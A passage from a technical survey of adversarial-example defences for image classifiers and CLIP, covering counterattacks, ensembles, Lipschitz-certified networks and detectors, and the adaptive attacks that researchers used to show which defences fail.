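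Anti-adversary changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its original prediction. Apart from rounding errors, the label never changes, so the defence could not have worked even in principle. The higher confidence flattens the loss, which misleads attacks that use gradients or scores. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of both the defended and undefended classifiers to 66.6%. Adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier lowered both to 63.7%.

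Attacking other defences required more inventive ways to compute gradients. Shi and colleagues' method is meant to clean the image in several stages, and treating the whole process as the identity function ignores the intermediate stages. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes each of them towards a wrong answer. With 1,000 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%. Shi and colleagues had often found FGSM stronger than PGD in their own tests, which is another example of the first warning sign.

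The best attack differed between defences, so Croce and colleagues recommend trying several kinds. An evaluator should transfer high-loss images from the base classifier, run black-box attacks that use scores and labels, and attack the full system with gradients, using several approximations if necessary. The result should always be reported with the accuracy of the base classifier alone. Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive defences promising, but a defence that multiplies the computation for every classification by 40 or 400 needs a much larger gain than any of these robust classifiers received.

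### Counterattacks for CLIP

Interest in test-time defences has revived because of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. It can therefore handle new classes without retraining. Adversarial training on one dataset makes CLIP more robust but damages this ability. In one comparison over 16 datasets, it lowered average clean accuracy from 61.51% to between 40% and 51%.

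Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, propose test-time counterattacks (TTC), which use an attack method to undo an attack. They observed that small random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image less than that of a clean one. They call this "false stability" and picture the image as trapped in a bad region of the embedding space. With E for CLIP's image encoder, the defence looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest:

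maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

The objective needs no label. The procedure has five steps:

1. Add random noise within the budget and measure how far the embedding moves, relative to its length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean, keep the noise and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, take two steps of PGD on the objective, or five if strong attacks are likely.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights proportional to exp(2i) for step i. With two steps, the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%.
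5. Classify the image with the resulting perturbation added.

The objective moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but not specifically toward the correct class. Too many steps can therefore damage the image, and the best number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC against ten-step PGD attacks on CLIP itself. At an attack budget of 1/255, TTC raised average robust accuracy over the 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.09% to 20.63% and clean accuracy fell to 55.99%. The drop in clean accuracy varied by dataset and was ten points on ImageNet at 1/255.

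Transformation ensembling, a much simpler method, came close at the smaller budget. It classifies nine views of the image, made by flipping and cropping, and combines the answers. It reached 33.28% at 1/255 with no loss of clean accuracy, but only 7.79% at 4/255, and its results varied widely between runs. Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary, adapted to CLIP, reached 13.81% and 12.01% at 1/255, and random noise alone reached 3.86%.

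All these figures assume an attacker who knows CLIP's weights but not what the user does to the image. Xing and colleagues follow earlier work on CLIP in studying attacks that maximise the model's own classification loss, and they assume the end user performs the counterattack privately. This fits an attacker who prepares images against the public model without knowing who will classify them, but not a white-box attacker, who knows the defence. The counterattack algorithm is published, so attackers can learn how it works. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get round test-time defences, and they discuss possible attacks on their own defence.

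### ATAC and the adaptive tests

Among later defences for CLIP, FPT-Noise sets the strength of the counterattack noise for each image, and Self-Calibrated Consistency uses agreement between altered views of the image to correct the result. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image, using 64 altered views and giving more weight to those whose embeddings lie close together. CLIPure cleans the image's embedding.

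Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, also correct the embedding, without any optimisation. They flip the image once and rotate it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, then measure how each change shifts the embedding. On a clean image the five shifts point in scattered directions. On an adversarial image they tend to agree, because each alteration partly undoes the attack. If dᵢ is the shift from the original embedding to that of altered copy i, and d̄ is the average shift, ATAC computes the agreement

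τ = (1/5) Σ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

The defence moves the embedding by 7d̄ if τ exceeds 0.85 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The paper's formula defines dᵢ with the opposite sign, which would push the embedding away from the altered copies, but the paper's explanation makes sense only with the sign used here.

Against an attacker unaware of the defence, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy over 13 datasets at 4/255. On the same datasets, clean accuracy is 62.57% for CLIP and 60.20% for ATAC. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the attack must have raised ATAC's accuracy. Su and Balogh explain that untargeted PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the true class, so the direction of the push reveals that class, and ATAC reverses the push.

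They tested this explanation with attacks that used no knowledge of ATAC, changing how much the attack reveals. At a budget of 127.5/255, ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.80% to 98.25%. An attacker with that budget could turn every picture the same grey, which would limit accuracy to about 10%. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, average accuracy over six datasets fell from about 81% to 54.13%. A targeted attack, which pushes the prediction towards one wrong class instead of away from the right one, lowered average accuracy to 35.44%.

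Su and Balogh then designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC. "Avoid" keeps the shifts from agreeing, so that ATAC doesn't correct the embedding. "Lure" makes them agree while maximising the loss of the whole system, so that the correction leads to a wrong class. Against TTC, they used their own Avoid attack and, under the name Lure, an attack that Xing and colleagues had proposed. The table separates the two kinds of test, all at 4/255. The last two columns cover six of the 13 datasets and show the more damaging adaptive attack, which was Lure in both cases.

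| Defence | Clean, 13 datasets | Unaware attacker, 13 datasets | Unaware attacker, six datasets | Adaptive attacker, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation ensembling | 62.96% | 8.63% | not given | not tested |
| TTC | 58.65% | 19.74% | 16.46% | 1.28% |
| R-TPT | 60.37% | 33.05% | not given | not tested |
| ATAC | 60.20% | 80.94% | 76.67% | 7.21% |

Under adaptive attack, ATAC loses more than nine-tenths of its apparent robustness and TTC loses nearly all of it. ATAC's remaining 7.21% is higher than undefended CLIP's nearly 0%, but it may fall further because an attacker could run both Lure and Avoid on each image and keep whichever works. Transformation ensembling and R-TPT have only unaware-attacker figures here, so the table does not show how they would rank under adaptive attack.

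Running time distinguishes the defences more reliably. On 1,000 images, undefended CLIP took 3.6 seconds, ATAC 18, TTC 21 and R-TPT 916. Su and Balogh also consider it an advantage that the Lure attack on ATAC takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 seconds for TTC. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument. They say that if two defences fail equally often, one is no more robust than the other just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

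## Defences that change the network or its training

Besides filtering the input, a developer who can retrain a classifier can change how its layers work, combine several networks, or add a term to the training loss, all without generating adversarial examples. Each of these changes alters the loss surface, which is how the loss varies with the image. Many early proposals made this surface harder for PGD to search but left adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

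### Dropping activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero whenever the network classifies an image. The chance of dropping an output depends on its size, and the network scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. The loss surface therefore changes each time the network runs.

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. They also had to fix the backward pass, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradient explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when an image counted as misclassified only if the network got it wrong on all ten draws, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%. Changing the share of dropped outputs made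 little difference.

### Keeping only the largest activations

An activation function is the non-linear step between a network's layers. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. In the paper's most robust version, k is a tenth of the layer's size.

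Suppose a layer outputs 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 2. The function passes on the two largest values, 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the function passes on that value instead of the second. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 5 and the third by −5, their contribution jumps from about 10 to about −10. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer such jumps lie very close together, so almost any small change to the image crosses one. The loss changes much more smoothly with the weights, so training still works.

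They said they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". On CIFAR-10, the new function lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 89.3% and raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 0.0% to 13.1%. In adversarially trained networks, it raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 50.7%. They expected BPDA to fail because an attacker would need a smooth substitute in every layer and the errors would accumulate.

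Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence without substitutes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. With 100 steps, this takes two million gradient computations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. Xiao and colleagues had measured 43.6% for adversarial training with ReLU, so the new function also seems to have made adversarial training much less effective. The attack used in training probably could not find strong adversarial examples on such a jagged loss surface.

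Xiao and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network. These examples fooled the network less often than white-box attacks did, which seemed to be evidence against masking. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start training from different weights. A black-box attack that used the network's own output scores would have been a better check.

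### Ensembles trained to disagree

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. If each network has different weaknesses, an image that fools one may not fool the rest. Pang and colleagues encouraged such differences during training. Their method, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) presents, minimises

Σ cross-entropy of each network − α · H − β · V²

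Here H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. V measures how much the networks disagree about the wrong classes. It is the volume spanned by the networks' probability vectors after the correct class is removed and each vector is scaled to length 1. For two networks, V² is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. For a picture of a dog, V² is 0 if both networks give all their remaining probability to "cat", and 1 if one gives it to "cat" and the other to "horse". Both can still be confident that the picture shows a dog, so the networks can disagree about the wrong classes without becoming less accurate.

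Even if the networks disagree about the second most likely class, one perturbation can still lower the correct class's score in all of them. An attacker can look for such a perturbation by following the gradient of the combined prediction. The training loss does not seem designed to mask this gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from 48.4% to 0% at ε = 0.01 mainly by running existing attacks properly. The original results already looked doubtful because the ensemble's reported accuracy at ε = 0.02 was 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network.

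Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other ensembles. The networks with error-correcting codes applied exponentials and then logarithms to their outputs, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these redundant steps and using a margin loss lowered accuracy to below 20%, and targeting each wrong class from five random starts completed the attack. EMPIR takes a majority vote among one full-precision network and two that store their values with two to four bits. PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities defeated it, even though the average doesn't always agree with the vote.

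Some methods try more directly to give the networks in an ensemble different weaknesses. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) describes one that trains each network on adversarial examples made against the others. This is a form of adversarial training, and it still offers no guarantee.

Another way to make networks differ is to train each on a different transformation of the images. An earlier defence did this with 72 transformations and seemed robust even when the attacker knew all the networks. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, separated reversible transformations, such as flips and rotations, from irreversible ones, such as blurring and compression. In ensembles that used only reversible transformations, PGD examples made against a single network lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Ensembles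 with irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy, and adding more networks hardly helped.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transformations, but they attacked those ensembles only with transfer attacks because they could not map a perturbation back through the transformation to the original image. BPDA was designed for such transformations, so the 50% figure may also be too high.

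### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The most prominent recent defence of this kind combines noise, several image resolutions and an ensemble inside a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took their inspiration from the small, constant movements of the human eye. For CIFAR images, the defence works as follows:

1. Make four copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, and enlarge them all to the same size.
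2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Stack the copies into one input with 12 channels instead of the usual three, and pass it through a network fine-tuned on such inputs.
4. Attach a linear classifier to each of many intermediate layers, so that every layer produces its own logits.
5. Combine these logits with a rule called CrossMax.

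The intermediate classifiers exploit a pattern that Fort and Lakshminarayanan found in an ordinary network. When an attack made the last layer label a dog as a car, classifiers attached to earlier layers mostly still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on later ones.

CrossMax combines the classifiers' logits in a way that limits the influence of any one layer, because in a plain average one layer with an extreme score could outweigh all the others. It first subtracts each classifier's highest logit from all of that classifier's logits. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value that any classifier gives that class. The final score for a class is the third-highest value across the layers, or the median when the ensemble consists of separate, equally good networks.

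The table shows the median version with three classifiers, one of which an attacker has pushed strongly towards "car". Each cell gives the scores for dog, car and cat, in that order.

| | Original logits | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Classifier B | 3, 1, 1 | 0, −2, −2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Classifier C (attacked) | 0, 20, 0 | −20, 0, −20 | −20, 0, −18 |
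| Combined | average: 2.3, 7.3, 0.3 | | median: 0, −2, −2 |

The average picks "car" and CrossMax picks "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that an ensemble of three complete models had about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, close to the best adversarially trained networks. A single model scored 53.12%. Both figures come from only 128 images, so the standard error is about four points. On CIFAR-100, the three-model ensemble reached about 48%, more than five points above the best result on the leaderboard.

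The gradients seemed to provide further evidence. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed an image to raise their network's score for a chosen class, recognisable features of that class appeared, whereas ordinary networks usually produce noise-like changes. They proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust. Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that produce meaningful changes, and a gradient that can be used to produce a recognisable object doesn't appear to be masked.

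### From 62% to 11%

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and plotted the loss around an image. The surface was full of spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the random draws, so most of the spikes came from the randomness.

CrossMax also masked the gradients. Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the model that averaged the layers' logits, attacked the copy, and tested the resulting images on the original model. These images fooled it far more often than images made by attacking it directly. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images from each dataset, averaged over ten runs.

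| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD on the copy, starting with a larger budget | 13.8% | 15.9% |
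| Best PGD and Auto-PGD attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The Auto-PGD attack allows perturbations of up to 3ε for the first 30% of its steps, 2ε for the next 30%, and ε for the rest. This lets it find a promising direction before it must stay within ε. Averaging over more than 100 draws per step did not consistently improve results.

On CIFAR-10, attacking the copy lowered accuracy by 21 points, averaging over draws by only another five, and the final adjustments by 16 more. An evaluator who stopped after the obvious adaptive attack would therefore have reported more than twice the final accuracy. The remaining 10.9% is better than an undefended network's 0% but far below what adversarial training achieves.

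Fort discovered the budget error described earlier, which had allowed perturbations ten times the permitted size in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack, credited him, and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The corrected attack still refutes the claim of high robustness for the released design. Zhang and colleagues did not directly test the three-model ensemble behind the 72% figure, or a version with light adversarial training that supposedly reached 78%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models.

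Zhang and colleagues still see value in using several resolutions. It helps people interpret and visualise what a model has learned, can turn a CLIP model into a controllable image generator, and produces adversarial examples that transfer to large commercial models. They also don't object to reviving old ideas, since adversarial training revived an approach that researchers had wrongly dismissed. But they reject meaningful gradients as proof of robustness. Some of their own successful perturbations were recognisable, such as one that made a cat look slightly more like a dog, and ME-Net also had interpretable gradients despite its low robustness.

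### Penalising the input gradient

Instead of making the gradient hard to use, a developer can train the network to have a small one. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017. One form of the penalty changes the training loss to

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The linear approximation behind FGSM explains the idea. Within a small ℓ2 budget ε, an attacker can raise the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, so a smaller gradient should leave less to gain. Training has to differentiate the gradient itself, which takes extra computation, but it needs no adversarial examples.

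The penalty has two weaknesses. It flattens the loss at the training images, but the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away. A network can also reduce the penalty without moving its decision boundary at all. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a lead of 2 in the logits, and this lead shrinks by 1 for every unit of ℓ2 distance. The wrong class has a probability of 0.12, so the length of the cross-entropy gradient is

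0.12 × 1 = 0.12

If training multiplies all the logits by 10, the lead becomes 20 and shrinks by 10 per unit. The wrong class's probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient's length is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The penalty has almost vanished, but the boundary is still two units away. Defensive distillation hid adversarial examples in this way, so a fair test of a gradient penalty needs an attack that works on the logits. Dividing the lead by the rate at which it can shrink gives the correct distance of 2 both before and after the scaling. If a developer can put an upper bound on that rate everywhere, the same division gives a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary.

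### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a network's logits z and the ℓ2 norm, this means

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on networks designed to satisfy a known bound of this kind. The bound turns the gap between the two largest logits into a certified radius, within which no perturbation can change the label. Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and u the change in the logits. The lead of y over j changes by u_y − u_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most √2‖u‖₂, and therefore at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The label cannot change while this is smaller than the lead, so the certified radius is

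r = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 · L)

Suppose L is 1 and the three largest logits are 3.2, 2.5 and 0.4. The gap between the top two is 0.7, so the radius is 0.7 / 1.414 ≈ 0.495. No attack, including future ones, can change the label with a perturbation shorter than that. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the radius stays the same.

The certificate takes one forward pass, whereas checking an ordinary ReLU network exactly is NP-complete. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is large enough.

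### Keeping the bound tight

Finding a small value of L is difficult. For a linear layer, L is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound for the whole network, but usually a very loose one. If each of 20 layers has a constant of 2, the product is about a million, and a gap of 0.7 certifies a radius of less than a millionth.

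The product is a loose bound because different layers may stretch vectors in different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4.

Most designs therefore give every layer a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. ReLU can shorten vectors by setting negative values to zero, so some networks replace it with MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values and keeps both. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes that this combination makes the bound tight.

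Orthogonal layers have been slow to train because an ordinary gradient step makes the weight matrix lose its orthogonality. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation at each step. They approximate the rotation with a short series and correct the accumulated error after every pass through the data. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

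### What the guarantee costs

The bound prevents the network from amplifying a small but important difference between two images, because it would amplify a perturbation of the same size equally. Attention, the main component of transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues report that Lipschitz networks often fail to fit even CIFAR-100 well. They also prove that, if pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite one, a filter that acts on one channel and preserves all distances can only shift the picture, perhaps reversing its sign. Such a filter cannot blur an image or pick out edges, so LipNeXt moves information between neighbouring positions with shifts alone. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduces a more efficient orthogonal layer, also describes the capability of Lipschitz networks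 as inherently limited.

These limits show in the results. For CIFAR-10, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* lists results for two earlier networks, with certified accuracy measured at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). SOC-20, with 27 million parameters, has 78.0% clean and 62.7% certified accuracy, while CPL XL, with 236 million, has 78.5% and 64.4%. The papers on LipNeXt and the network with the more efficient orthogonal layer both claim better results than their predecessors. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1, and accuracy was still rising as they enlarged the network.

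The leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is more than three times the radius certified for SOC-20 and CPL XL. The comparison isn't exact, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and the AutoAttack figure is an upper bound. Even so, 78% clean accuracy is low for networks certified at so small a radius.

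The certificates give even less protection against ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a radius of 36/255 covers changes of only

(36/255) / √3,072 ≈ 0.65/255

per value, which is less than one step on the 256-level scale of an image file. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 1 covers about 0.66/255. Both figures are far below the usual ℓ∞ budgets, so these certificates say nothing about most of the attacks used to test the other defences.

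## Detecting and rejecting adversarial images

A detector lets a classifier reject an image instead of labelling it. Rejecting an altered image seems easier than classifying it correctly, because it only requires detecting that something is wrong. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) suggests that a drone could return to base after detecting an attack, or that an online service could block the customer who sent the image.

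### Measuring a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images rejected. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

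False alarms matter more than they seem to, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 images, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. The share of alarms that are attacks is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the share would be 8.7%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

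Accuracy on accepted images is a third measure, and it can be misleading on its own. Suppose a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 clean images right, and the detector rejects 50 images, including 20 that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy on the accepted images rises from 93% to 900/950, or 94.7%, but the system now gives 30 fewer correct answers.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a stricter measure, robust accuracy with detection. An image counts as a success only if the system accepts and correctly classifies the clean version, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero. The system must also either reject or correctly classify every altered version within the perturbation budget.

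### Neighbours in feature space

Many detectors assume that adversarial images lie in unusual regions of the network's feature space. Feinman and colleagues measured how densely training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer, and treated low density as a sign that the image might be adversarial. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density does not capture how the neighbours are arranged.

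Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by four and the volume of a ball by eight, which correspond to dimensions of two and three. With r₁ to r_k for the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]

If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. The LID rises to 8.5 if the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, because most of the neighbours are then almost as far away as the farthest one, as they are in a high-dimensional space. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID, because a perturbation can move an image in many directions that natural images don't vary in.

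The detector computes an image's local intrinsic dimensionality at every layer of the classifier, using 100 clean images as possible neighbours, and feeds the results to a logistic regression. The regression was trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images, while the classifier was left unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the detector achieved an AUC of 98.94% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 82.38% against the one-step gradient attack.

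Ma and colleagues also added the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to the attack's loss, and the detector caught every attempt. But this detector, one of the nine ICLR defences, was defeated by high-confidence examples made without knowledge of it, so Ma and colleagues' own attack must have been weak. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID was also ineffective on examples made on a different network.

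### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues compare the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying, or "squeezing", the image. If p is the vector of class probabilities and s is the squeezing step, the score is

‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

The score ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier gives an adversarial picture of a dog 95% for "car" and 5% for "dog", and squeezing changes this to 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.75, so the score is 1.5, above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14. If squeezing only changes a clean image's top probability from 90% to 85%, with the rest on one other class, the score is 0.1.

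The CIFAR-10 version squeezes each image in three ways: it reduces the bit depth, takes the median of small groups of pixels, and averages similar patches. It then uses the highest of the three scores. The threshold depends only on clean images, so the detector needs no training on adversarial examples, but Xu and colleagues did use adversarial examples to choose the best combination of squeezers.

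On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 84.5% of successful attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. It caught every ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner example but only 20.8% of FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger perturbations survive the squeezing. At a false-alarm rate of 1.28%, the overall detection rate fell to 61.9%.

Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack by He and colleagues, which adds the detector's score to the Carlini–Wagner loss, but only on MNIST. The untargeted version succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the perturbation, but on only 1% at ε = 0.3. The 1% result is weak evidence of robustness because the attack relied on random restarts and had no gradient through the rounding step, although BPDA could have supplied one. Xu and colleagues also seem to have clipped finished perturbations to the budget instead of searching within it.

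*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks bypass the combined detector with little visible distortion.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector has two goals, and pursuing them separately may undo progress on one or the other. Carlini and Wagner combined them by treating rejection as an extra class. Let zᵢ be the classifier's logits and D(x) the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. The extra class gets the logit

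z_reject = (D(x) + 1) · max zᵢ

If the largest ordinary logit is positive, z_reject exceeds it exactly when D(x) is positive. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 4, "cat" has 8 and D(x) is 0.5. Then z_reject is 12, and the system rejects the image. If the attack lowers D(x) to −0.25, z_reject falls to 6 and the system accepts the image as a cat. The attacker can therefore run the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack with "cat" as the target, and it will automatically work against the true class or the detector, whichever is the main obstacle.

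Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, and none withstood an attack designed for it. The table covers six of them and gives average distances for targeted attacks.

| Detector | Trained on adversarial images | Result when the attacker ignores it | ℓ2 distance without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | Yes | 98.5% detected (MNIST) | 2.05, 2.26 |
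| Separate network that reads the pixels | Yes | 98% detected (MNIST) | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | Yes | 81% detected, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Density of features | No, only a threshold | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 2.05, 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Variation under random dropout | No, only a threshold | 75% detected (MNIST) | 2.05, 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | No | 80% no longer misclassified | No increase |

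The first detector requires retraining the classifier on adversarial images, so it doesn't avoid adversarial retraining. The separate networks don't change the classifier, but Carlini and Wagner found that using a second network was among the least effective approaches, because an attack can fool both networks.

To evade the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's loss. The penalty falls to zero once the image lies in a denser region than half of the training images, so the attack doesn't make the image more typical than necessary. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need the penalty, because 80% of ordinary adversarial examples already had a higher density than the original images.

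The dropout detector switches off random parts of the network and rejects images whose predictions vary too much. It still caught 60% of the examples made with the extra-class method, because the detector's score depends on probabilities instead of logits. Carlini and Wagner succeeded 98% of the time by instead averaging the attack loss over many fixed dropout patterns, so that nearly every pattern gave the same wrong answer.

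They considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average ℓ2 distance between original and adversarial images to 1.1, more than twice the usual budget of 0.5. The perturbations were still imperceptible, and an untargeted attack might need smaller ones.

Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector using principal component analysis, which describes images as combinations of shared patterns. They found that the rarest patterns contributed far more to adversarial images than to clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels of MNIST, which are almost always black in clean images but not in adversarial ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the rare patterns unchanged.

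### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for half the perturbation budget. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε on some clean image x, and an attacker produces x̂ within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂ and return that image's label.
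3. If there is no such image, guess.

The search in step 2 must succeed, because the detector accepts the clean image x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different image, x′, but by the triangle inequality x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any image it accepts there. The new classifier is therefore at least as accurate on clean images as the detector, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

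Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Consider an altered image at distance ε from the original. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the image. This conversion lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary.

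Both constructions ignore how much computation they need. Searching every image within ε/2 is intractable for a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier or show that practical detection is as hard as practical classification. But the constructions need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time would help.

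If it wouldn't, the theorem provides a quick check on detection claims. Many papers give only error rates, from which Tramèr calculates a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − clean error

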